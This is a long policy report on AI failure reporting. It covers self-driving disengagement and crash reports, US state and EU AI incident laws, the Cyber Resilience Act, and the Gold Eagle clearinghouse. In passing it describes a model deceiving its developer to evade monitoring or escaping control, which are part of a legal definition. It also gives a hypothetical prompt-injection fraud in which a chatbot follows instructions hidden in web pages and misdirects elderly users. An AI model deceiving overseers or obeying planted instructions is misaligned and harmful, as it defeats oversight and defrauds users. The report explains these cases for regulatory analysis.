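On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and it released them on 29 September. Between those dates, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children. No court had ruled against OpenAI, so the lawsuit's influence must have come from the publicity and the prospect of damages, which are hard to separate.

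The lawsuit cannot explain all the improvement in ChatGPT's answers. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 60% of its responses in difficult conversations about self-harm were undesirable until July 2025, falling to 20% in August and September and 8% from October. The largest drop came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, before the Raines sued. The October drop came after both the lawsuit and the start of the federal inquiry. These figures cover users of all ages, so they do not show how much the parental controls helped.

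A database is unlikely to alert a developer in a case like this, because the AIID's editors often rely on court papers, which the developer receives as the defendant.

### What the databases are for

The people who run the databases can fairly reply that they did not build them to direct repairs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the AI Incident Database (AIID) aims to make similar incidents less likely. The AIID invites people who build AI systems to look up how earlier ones have gone wrong. If a company read about Grok and added a filter to its own image tool before launch, users would benefit, but a study of official responses would not detect the change. Atherton and McGregor recommend the AIID to researchers as a map of documented events and public claims, but warn them not to treat it as a complete count.

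The defence is weaker for preventing repeat incidents, because news articles rarely explain why a system failed in enough detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The aviation databases that inspired the AIID rely on specialist investigators. Richards and colleagues mention one AI incident with comparable evidence, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. A researcher could identify 24 sources of risk in that crash, largely because public agencies had investigated it and published their findings.

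## What happened when regulators required reports of self-driving failures?

Public agencies know more about the failures of self-driving cars than about most other AI failures because they require companies to report them. California has required reports since 2014 and the US government since 2021, and together these form the longest record of its kind. The reports have helped regulators find dangerous behaviour, and some have led to recalls. But they have been a poor way to compare companies, and in 2026 California abandoned its best-known measure.

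### California's disengagement reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how many disengagements occurred. A disengagement was when a car left automated mode because the technology had failed or because "safe operation" required the test driver to take "immediate" manual control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from self-driving cars, points out that California did not clearly define "safe operation" or "immediate".

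Companies therefore had to decide for themselves which takeovers to count. Some left out those they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* describes how Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to find out what would have happened without them. Companies also gave their test drivers different instructions. A company that told drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would score worse than one that told them to wait, even though it was testing more carefully.

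In 2017 Mercedes had a disengagement almost every mile and Nissan had one every 208 miles, according to The Robot Report, while Waymo reported one every 5,600 miles. Much of that gap probably reflected how well the cars drove, but some of it may have come from differences in what each company counted and where it tested. The reports did not record how far the cars had driven on each type of road.

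Road type can change the score a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car has one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 miles on the highway. Its software does not change from one year to the next, but the company moves most of its testing to the highway:

| | City miles | Highway miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 1,235 |
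| Second year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 4,167 |

The score more than triples although the car is no safer on either type of road. The company has also learned less about city driving, where its car has the most trouble.

### Did the measure change what companies did?

The measure clearly influenced what companies and the press said in public. Waymo published a blog post about its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The same month, Matthews (2019), in *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif*, reported that Waymo had the best rate and Apple the worst. Two years later, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with 29,945 miles and General Motors' Cruise close behind with 28,520. People made these comparisons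 even though the DMV has warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

*Developing IncidentUI* (2023) reports that a test car at the chip maker Nvidia could not return to automated mode after a disengagement until the staff on board had filled in a survey about the cause. The survey also asked about passengers' comfort, so Nvidia may have wanted the information for its own engineers as much as for the state.

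Critics' more serious worry is that companies would choose easier roads or discourage drivers from taking over. Multitask theory predicts this, since the state counted disengagements but not how difficult the driving was. No published study seems to have documented a company doing either to improve its score. Many companies did much of their testing outside California, where the state's reporting rule did not apply, but they could have had other reasons. To test the prediction, a researcher would need each company's miles by road type and its instructions to drivers, from before and after the press began ranking the scores.

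### Why California dropped the count

In April 2025 the California DMV still planned to keep disengagement reports and make them stricter. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories. Companies would have had to include takeovers that their simulations later found unnecessary, presumably because some had been leaving these out. The DMV argued that the reports showed which conditions gave the cars trouble. It used them to discuss repairs with companies and to assess applications to test without a driver.

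The companies opposed the plan collectively. They argued that drivers often took over for routine reasons or as a precaution, and that other measures had a closer connection to safety. The DMV came to agree. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and the state adopted rules without them on 28 April 2026. In their place, companies must report:

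- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably;
- driverless cars that become immobilised;
- hard braking during tests, if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more;
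- miles driven, so that the DMV can calculate rates;
- crashes, on the same terms as the federal government requires.

Police can also issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. This gives the state a record of failures that does not depend on the company's judgment.

The new measures fix only some of the old problems. A company still has to decide whether a driver took over because of a system failure. Suppose a car's sensors and computer work normally, but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver brakes. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out of its report, even though a regulator would want to know about that kind of mistake.

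Hard braking is easier to define because the car can measure it, but it is not always a failure, since a car should stop sharply for a child. The DMV raised its original threshold partly to avoid counting such cases, and limited the measure to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. The measure will therefore miss hard braking on slower city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

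The DMV also dropped a requirement in the first draft for companies to explain, when applying to change their driverless tests, the cause of each hard-braking event and what they had done about it. It did so because the requirement would have involved too much manual work, though the DMV can still ask about particular incidents. It will now receive more consistent data about the cars' behaviour, but fewer routine explanations of what companies have fixed.

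### The federal crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes instead of takeovers. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads nationwide. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in some conditions, and driver assistance that can steer and control speed at the same time while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report by having the system hand back control just before impact.

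NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines, counted from when the company learns of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
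| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |

Some cheaper crashes also count for automated driving, for instance if no other vehicle was involved.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest version gave companies more time to report the worst crashes; those reports had previously been due within a day. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. In most cases only one company now has to report each crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the narrower scope and the failure to deal with underreporting. The order stayed in place even though one of the incoming president's transition teams had reportedly recommended scrapping it. The 2025 version was still current in May 2026, and its requirements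 run until April 2028.

NHTSA publishes the reports as public data files that include the company, the model, the month and what the car hit. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that this can hide critical details. Without the written account, an outsider may know that a car hit a cyclist but not whether it failed to detect the cyclist or detected them but braked too late.

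### Why the totals mislead

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. Some of these cars send data to the manufacturer after a crash, but for others, the manufacturer may learn of the crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers with better data may therefore report more crashes.

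Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 90, while the other relies on its customers and learns of 30. The first has three times as many crashes in the public files, though its cars are no more dangerous. It could make its record look better by collecting less data, but that would also make its cars harder to repair. There is no documented case of a manufacturer doing this, but the reporting rule doesn't discourage it.

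NHTSA partly addresses the problem by defining broadly when a company knows about a crash. News stories, customer complaints and lawsuits all count as notice, and the company must report the crash even if it has not verified the claim. This makes it harder for a company to ignore a crash, but crashes it never hears about still go unreported.

Crash totals are also misleading without miles driven, which the federal order does not require companies to report. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has four times as many crashes as one with 10 in 1 million, but only a fifth of the crash rate (2 per million miles against 10). Even comparing rates would be unfair if one fleet drove mostly on quiet suburban roads.

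### From crash reports to recalls

By April 2023, NHTSA had used the crash reports to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving equipment, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). For a self-driving fleet, a recall often means the company updates the software in cars it already operates.

A pattern of reports can lead to a recall, as it did with Cruise. NHTSA had received reports of Cruise cars that braked sharply and were then hit from behind. It had also heard of cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which companies had to report only if there was a crash. It opened an investigation into both problems in December 2022. In August 2024, Cruise recalled almost 1,200 cars to correct the braking, and NHTSA closed the investigation.

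The recall came 20 months after the investigation began, whereas CISA gives agencies days or weeks to deal with an exploited flaw. This is partly because CISA lists a flaw only once a remedy exists, while NHTSA had to establish whether there was a defect. By the time of the recall, Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road because of a much worse crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

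Cruise's reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company accepted a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports and closer supervision by NHTSA. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The order's current maximum civil penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

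Cruise's report left out the dragging, the detail NHTSA most needed to decide on a repair. Without it, the report described a car hitting a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path, which might have suggested an unavoidable accident. The dragging revealed a fault in how the software responded after the collision, which Cruise could correct. A company can comply with a duty to report a failure and still conceal the detail that points to its cause.

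Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly because of the crash, but also because the business was expensive and faced strong competition.

California has also acted after a single crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The state withdrew the company's permit soon after learning of the crash, according to a report that the California State Assembly quotes.

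### Dangerous failures without a crash

A crash report does not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it, though the delay could kill a patient. Under symmetric user risk, that death counts the same as one in a collision. NHTSA can still recognise and investigate such failures without a crash total. Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that in July 2026 the agency demanded that self-driving companies present solutions by the end of the month for cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.

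California's 2026 rules cover part of this gap by requiring reports of immobilised cars. They also let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously the DMV could only stop a company's operations completely, which made it harder to justify acting on a limited problem.

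The DMV used this kind of restriction against Waymo in November 2026, when it banned the company's cars from state freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard".

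A restriction like this protects people while the company works on a repair. For test permits, the DMV keeps a restriction in place until the company submits data on how it addressed the problem. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the cause, because a quick but incomplete repair may not satisfy the regulator. The restriction could also draw engineers away from more dangerous problems, for instance if Waymo moved them from city driving to construction zones to regain access to freeways. No study appears to have measured whether reporting rules or restrictions have had this effect on self-driving companies.

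### How far does driving resemble other uses of AI?

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the problem with totals applies to any AI system in public use. They add that the developer usually has the best data but also a stake in the result, so outsiders need to be able to check how it defined and counted failures. Their argument is conceptual, with driving as the main example, and they have not tested their proposals.

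Driving has an obvious unit of use, the mile, so crash rates can be calculated. Researchers compared Waymo's crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in similar conditions. Even this was a small sample for comparing deaths, which are so rare that a reliable comparison could take hundreds of millions of miles.

Chatbot use has no standard unit comparable to a mile driven. One conversation may be a single question about the weather, while another may be weeks of advice to someone in distress. A developer could report harms per million conversations, but that rate would fall if the chatbot attracted many more users with trivial questions, just as a self-driving company's disengagement rate improves when its cars drive more highway miles. Separate rates for medical advice, programming and other uses would help if developers classified conversations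 in the same way.

Crashes are also hard to hide completely, because they leave damaged vehicles and injured people, and often witnesses and a police report. In the Cruise case, investigators could compare the company's account with video from the car. By contrast, a person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never tell anyone where the advice came from, and the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what happened afterwards.

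Like makers of privately owned cars with driver assistance, and unlike robotaxi operators, developers of general-purpose AI see only some of the harm their products cause. The company that looks hardest for harm will therefore have the most to report. NHTSA's rule that unverified complaints, news stories and lawsuits count as knowledge could apply to AI developers with little change.

Targeted restrictions would carry over less easily. A regulator can identify a freeway on a map and check whether Waymo's cars are using it. It could similarly order a developer to turn off a distinct function, such as editing photographs of real people. A ban on medical advice from a general chatbot would be much harder to enforce, because users can ask for it in many ways and the model may not recognise every request.

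## What must AI developers now report to governments?

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to report serious failures, much as the US government requires self-driving companies to report crashes. New York and Illinois will also require AI developers to report such failures from 1 January 2027. The state laws cover only catastrophes and a few other extreme events. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the KEV catalog, because it requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. No government appears to publish a list of exploited AI failures with deadlines for fixing them.

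### Five laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ basic calculations. Only the largest models need that many. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The EU AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

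| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm and a few other extreme events | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | At most an anonymised yearly summary | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | At most an anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | None |
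| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Some audit results | None in the bill's summary |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Suppliers | Death or other serious harm | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | Nothing routinely | Yes |
| EU AI Act: most capable models | Developers | Death or other serious harm | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Nothing routinely | Must report possible remedies |
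| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours | National security team and ENISA | Some flaws, after a fix | From December 2027 |

### The state laws

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
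- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

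These thresholds leave out most of the harm that AI incident databases record. One incident that kills 60 people can qualify, but 100 separate incidents that each kill one person usually do not, even though they are worse when measured by symmetric user risk. Legislators in both states wanted to give governments early warning of extreme dangers, not to help developers rank ordinary failures. The laws also do not separate attacks, such as stealing a model's weights, from failures that need no attacker, such as a model deceiving its developer.

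New York's reporting deadline is harder to put off than California's. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they conclude that an incident has happened or know enough to reasonably believe so. A long internal investigation therefore does not postpone the report. In both states, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

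The reports can be very short. Each state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Neither law requires the developer to explain the cause or describe a repair, and developers that learn more later may amend their reports but don't have to. Cruise's report of its San Francisco crash left out the detail that pointed to the fault in its software, and a report this brief could easily omit such a detail too. But both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

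Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature reasoned that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Officials can share a report with other parts of government, including federal agencies, but the laws provide no way to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, and New York's must start a year later. The summaries are anonymised and combine many reports, so they won't show whether a particular company fixed a particular failure.

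Some pressure to fix failures comes from developers' own published commitments. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it responds to critical incidents. A company that promised to repair dangerous failures within a week could be penalized for taking a month, but one that promised only to "respond appropriately" would face little risk of a penalty. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither state's penalties apply to them.

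New York's new office can make rules that require follow-up reports after an incident, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. If those reports had to include what the developer changed, the state would get the information about repairs that the present form leaves out.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the laws in California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent outside party, with rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor might notice that a developer had reported a failure and done nothing about it, which would be hard to learn from an anonymised summary.

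### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes one person's death or seriously harms property, the environment or someone's health. An incident is also serious if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. They generally have 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also investigate and take corrective action. This is the only one of the five laws that directly ties a duty to fix the problem to the report. Suppliers must tell the regulator before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

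These duties will have little practical effect for some time. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under the Act's other set of duties, which cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, along with possible ways to correct them. If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did in his case, its developer might well have to tell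 the AI Office. California would not require a report of a single death like this unless the developer had lost control of the model or someone had tampered with its weights.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest existing law to a registry of exploited AI failures. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected hardware in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are using it. Unlike CISA's deadlines, which apply to the agencies that install a patch, this duty applies to the company that has to write it.

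The maker files its reports through a single online platform, and they go at the same time to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The fuller notice describes the flaw, how attackers use it, and what the maker and its users can do. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

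Suppose a company learns at noon on 1 March that criminals are using a flaw in its chatbot app, and releases a fix on 10 April. The first warning is due by noon on 2 March, the fuller notice by noon on 4 March and the final report by 24 April.

A late patch can delay a KEV entry but not the first two reports under the EU law. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it does not, the national security team can. These rules could help people who use a product no government agency has bought, because the duty to report does not depend on who the victims are or how much they lose.

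The reporting rules set no deadline for fixing a flaw. If the company in the example released its fix in June, its final report would be due later that month. A separate duty to fix flaws "without delay" begins on 11 December 2027, as do the law's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. For now, a maker's main reasons to hurry are that officials know about the flaw and that its users may know too.

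Like the duty to report car crashes, this duty depends on what the maker knows, so an AI company that doesn't look for attacks will have fewer to report.

### Which AI products does it cover?

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware, along with any remote processing that the maker provides and the product depends on. A chatbot app on a phone is one such product. If the app can't work without a model on the company's servers, the model's processing counts as part of the product.

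The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it covers websites and online services only when they support a product it covers. The same failure in the same model could therefore be reportable when people use the model through an app but not through a browser. Most large AI companies offer both, so they would have to report many failures anyway, but a small company with only a website might not.

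The Act would apply to tools like Langflow and LiteLLM, which are ordinary software, if their makers supply them as part of a business, even if the basic version is free. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it are exempt. Whether the Act covers models that people download and run themselves is less clear, because it defines software as computer code and a model consists mostly of numbers. Cars and medical devices have their own EU rules and are outside the Act.

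The Act's definition of a vulnerability may also suit AI better than the one behind CVE identifiers. The EU law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a cyber threat includes anything that could harm a system's users or other people. A model's tendency to follow a stranger's hidden instructions could reasonably count as a susceptibility. But the Act's preamble describes exploitation as a security breach, and a company could argue that a misleading answer is not one.

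There is little evidence so far of how companies interpret these terms. The duty is less than three months old, and ENISA does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. Its first required study of trends in the reports is due by September 2028. ENISA can add a reported flaw to its public database once a fix exists, but only if the flaw is already publicly known and the maker agrees. The database's count of exploited flaws does not show how many reports makers have filed, since ENISA also draws on other lists.

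### A fraud against elderly users

Suppose criminals discover that a popular chatbot follows instructions hidden in web pages. They plant instructions on hundreds of pages, and when people ask the chatbot for their bank's phone number, it gives them the criminals' number instead. Over three months, 2,000 elderly users lose an average of $5,000, or $10 million in total. These numbers are invented, but the method is a form of prompt injection, which attackers already use.

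California would not require a report. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretence, which describes this fraud well, but the loss is 1% of the $1 billion threshold. At $5,000 per victim, exceeding the threshold would take more than 200,000 victims in a single incident. The criminals also directed the fraud themselves, so it would be hard to argue that the model acted without human oversight. The result is the same under New York's definition, and probably under Illinois's too, since its law follows the other two.

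The EU AI Act might require a report. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed would not apply even once they begin. If the underlying model has systemic risk, the developer would have to decide whether $10 million in losses is serious harm to property. The answer could depend on whether the developer treats the fraud as one incident or as 2,000 incidents of $5,000 each. A regulator may not consider a $5,000 loss serious, though it could be most of a pensioner's savings.

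Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer would probably have to report the fraud within 24 hours of learning about it if people use the chatbot through an app. An attacker has used a weakness in the product against its users, and the Act sets no minimum loss. The case for reporting would be much weaker if the criminals had instead jailbroken the chatbot on their own account and used it to write convincing letters that cheated the same victims out of the same amount. They would have broken the developer's rules, but they might not have attacked anyone's system in the sense the Act requires.

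None of the five laws would set a deadline for the developer to stop the fraud. The closest would be the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix flaws without delay, which applies from December 2027.

### Gold Eagle

The US federal government has chosen voluntary cooperation instead. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July.

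Gold Eagle deals with the kind of backlog that Project Glasswing created. It is meant to stop several teams from scanning the same program, confirm that reported flaws are real, remove duplicates, and help get the most urgent flaws fixed. It does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

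The Treasury leads the project with support from CISA and the Department of Defense. The White House (2026) credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with helping to build it but did not name them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it will take part. An official said the project would use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

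Early descriptions disagreed about how reports are routed. The law firm Steptoe wrote that people send reports to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC, which refers them to Gold Eagle. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August describes the reverse order for flaws found by AI. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle sorts these reports first, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE. People who find flaws by traditional means should keep using VINCE directly.

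### How will Gold Eagle rank flaws?

The government has not published its ranking rules. It will most likely use the method that CERT/CC and CISA already share, which is the basis for the deadlines in BOD 26-04. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points to this method but adds that officials have not explained how they will set priorities. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

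Most flaws that reach Gold Eagle will not have been exploited yet, so a ranking would have to be based on predicted attacks rather than recorded ones. The government has some knowledge of likely targets because it tracks what foreign spies and criminal gangs are after. But Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and K&L Gates expects an early emphasis on banks. A flaw in software that only households use could therefore rank low even if many people stood to lose money.

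Outside help with patches could reduce the burden that the ranking puts on developers. An official told The Record that a team of engineers from government and industry would help fix the flaws as well as sort them. If the team writes the patch for an urgent flaw, a volunteer maintainer has more time for the others. The maintainer still has to check the patch, and the government has not revealed how many engineers there are.

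### What remains unsettled

It is unclear who has promised to do what under the Gold Eagle Initiative. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists among the open questions which software the project will test, how long it will keep flaws secret, and whether software companies will commit to writing patches. Without that commitment, a high ranking would not oblige a company to fix a flaw.

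Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size and warns that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

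Other specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that the project may be unnecessary. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor believes private companies are already doing the work well, and several industry groups have started similar projects. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, one of those companies, considers the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated" because companies have become better at sorting AI's findings. That may be true of large companies, but curl's maintainer rejected more than half of the published Glasswing reports on the program.

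Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. That protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035. A White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". K&L Gates cautions that even if Congress renews the law, reports sent through a university-run platform may not be protected.

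### Flaws that AI finds and failures of AI

In practice, Gold Eagle, the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", handles flaws that AI models find, mostly in programs that have nothing to do with AI. The order refers only to software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse's name could suggest that it collects failures of AI systems, and the Congressional Research Service's broader description of it, as a centre for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", could include them.

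Gold Eagle is built for ordinary software flaws that AI discovers. If Claude finds a memory error in a file-transfer program, for example, the program's maintainers have to fix it. Gold Eagle could also take a report about Langflow, because Langflow's flaws are in ordinary code, and perhaps one about a data leak like EchoLeak. When Grok undressed people in photographs, however, the AI system itself had failed, and xAI had to fix it. Nothing in the order or the fact sheet suggests that Gold Eagle would accept a report about a jailbreak, a false medical answer or a chatbot that helps with fraud.

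### Is there an official registry of exploited AI failures?

No government seems to publish a list of named AI model failures. The KEV catalog is public and has deadlines, but it includes a failure in an AI product only if the failure has a CVE identifier. The state laws and the EU AI Act cover model failures, but the reports are confidential. California and New York would have to change their laws to turn these reports into a public list of named failures, because the yearly summaries must be anonymous.

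American officials can act against a model without a list of exploited flaws. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, offline, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record. Officials were worried about what the models could do in a cyberattack, not about a flaw that someone had exploited. Unlike a company facing a KEV deadline, Anthropic had no published criteria to follow.

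Two 2024 bills in Congress would have created something close to a registry of AI flaws, but without repair deadlines, and neither became law. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a Senate bill by Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents from voluntary reports. It would also have had officials adapt the CVE programme to AI or develop a new process for tracking AI vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a House bill, would have added AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database.

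More recent federal proposals focus on testing models before release. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of some models, and a 2026 discussion draft on transparency and security testing. It does not describe either as creating a list of exploited failures. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing channels. Sharing this information could expand the present system but would not create a separate registry.

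If Congress created a federal reporting system, it could replace much of the state reporting without new state laws. California and New York both let their agencies accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Under New York's law, developers that choose this route must still send the state a copy of each report.

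## Would an official registry of exploited AI failures distort developers' priorities?

An official registry would probably distort developers' priorities to some extent, but users would be worse off only if it displaced more valuable safety work. No government has run such a registry, so this answer is an inference from the record of similar lists and reporting rules, and from research into how developers repair AI models.

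The registry would be a public government list of AI failures that people have exploited, with a deadline for fixing each one. Unlike the KEV catalog, it could list failures in a model's behaviour that don't qualify for a CVE identifier, and its deadlines would bind the developer, since only the developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers.

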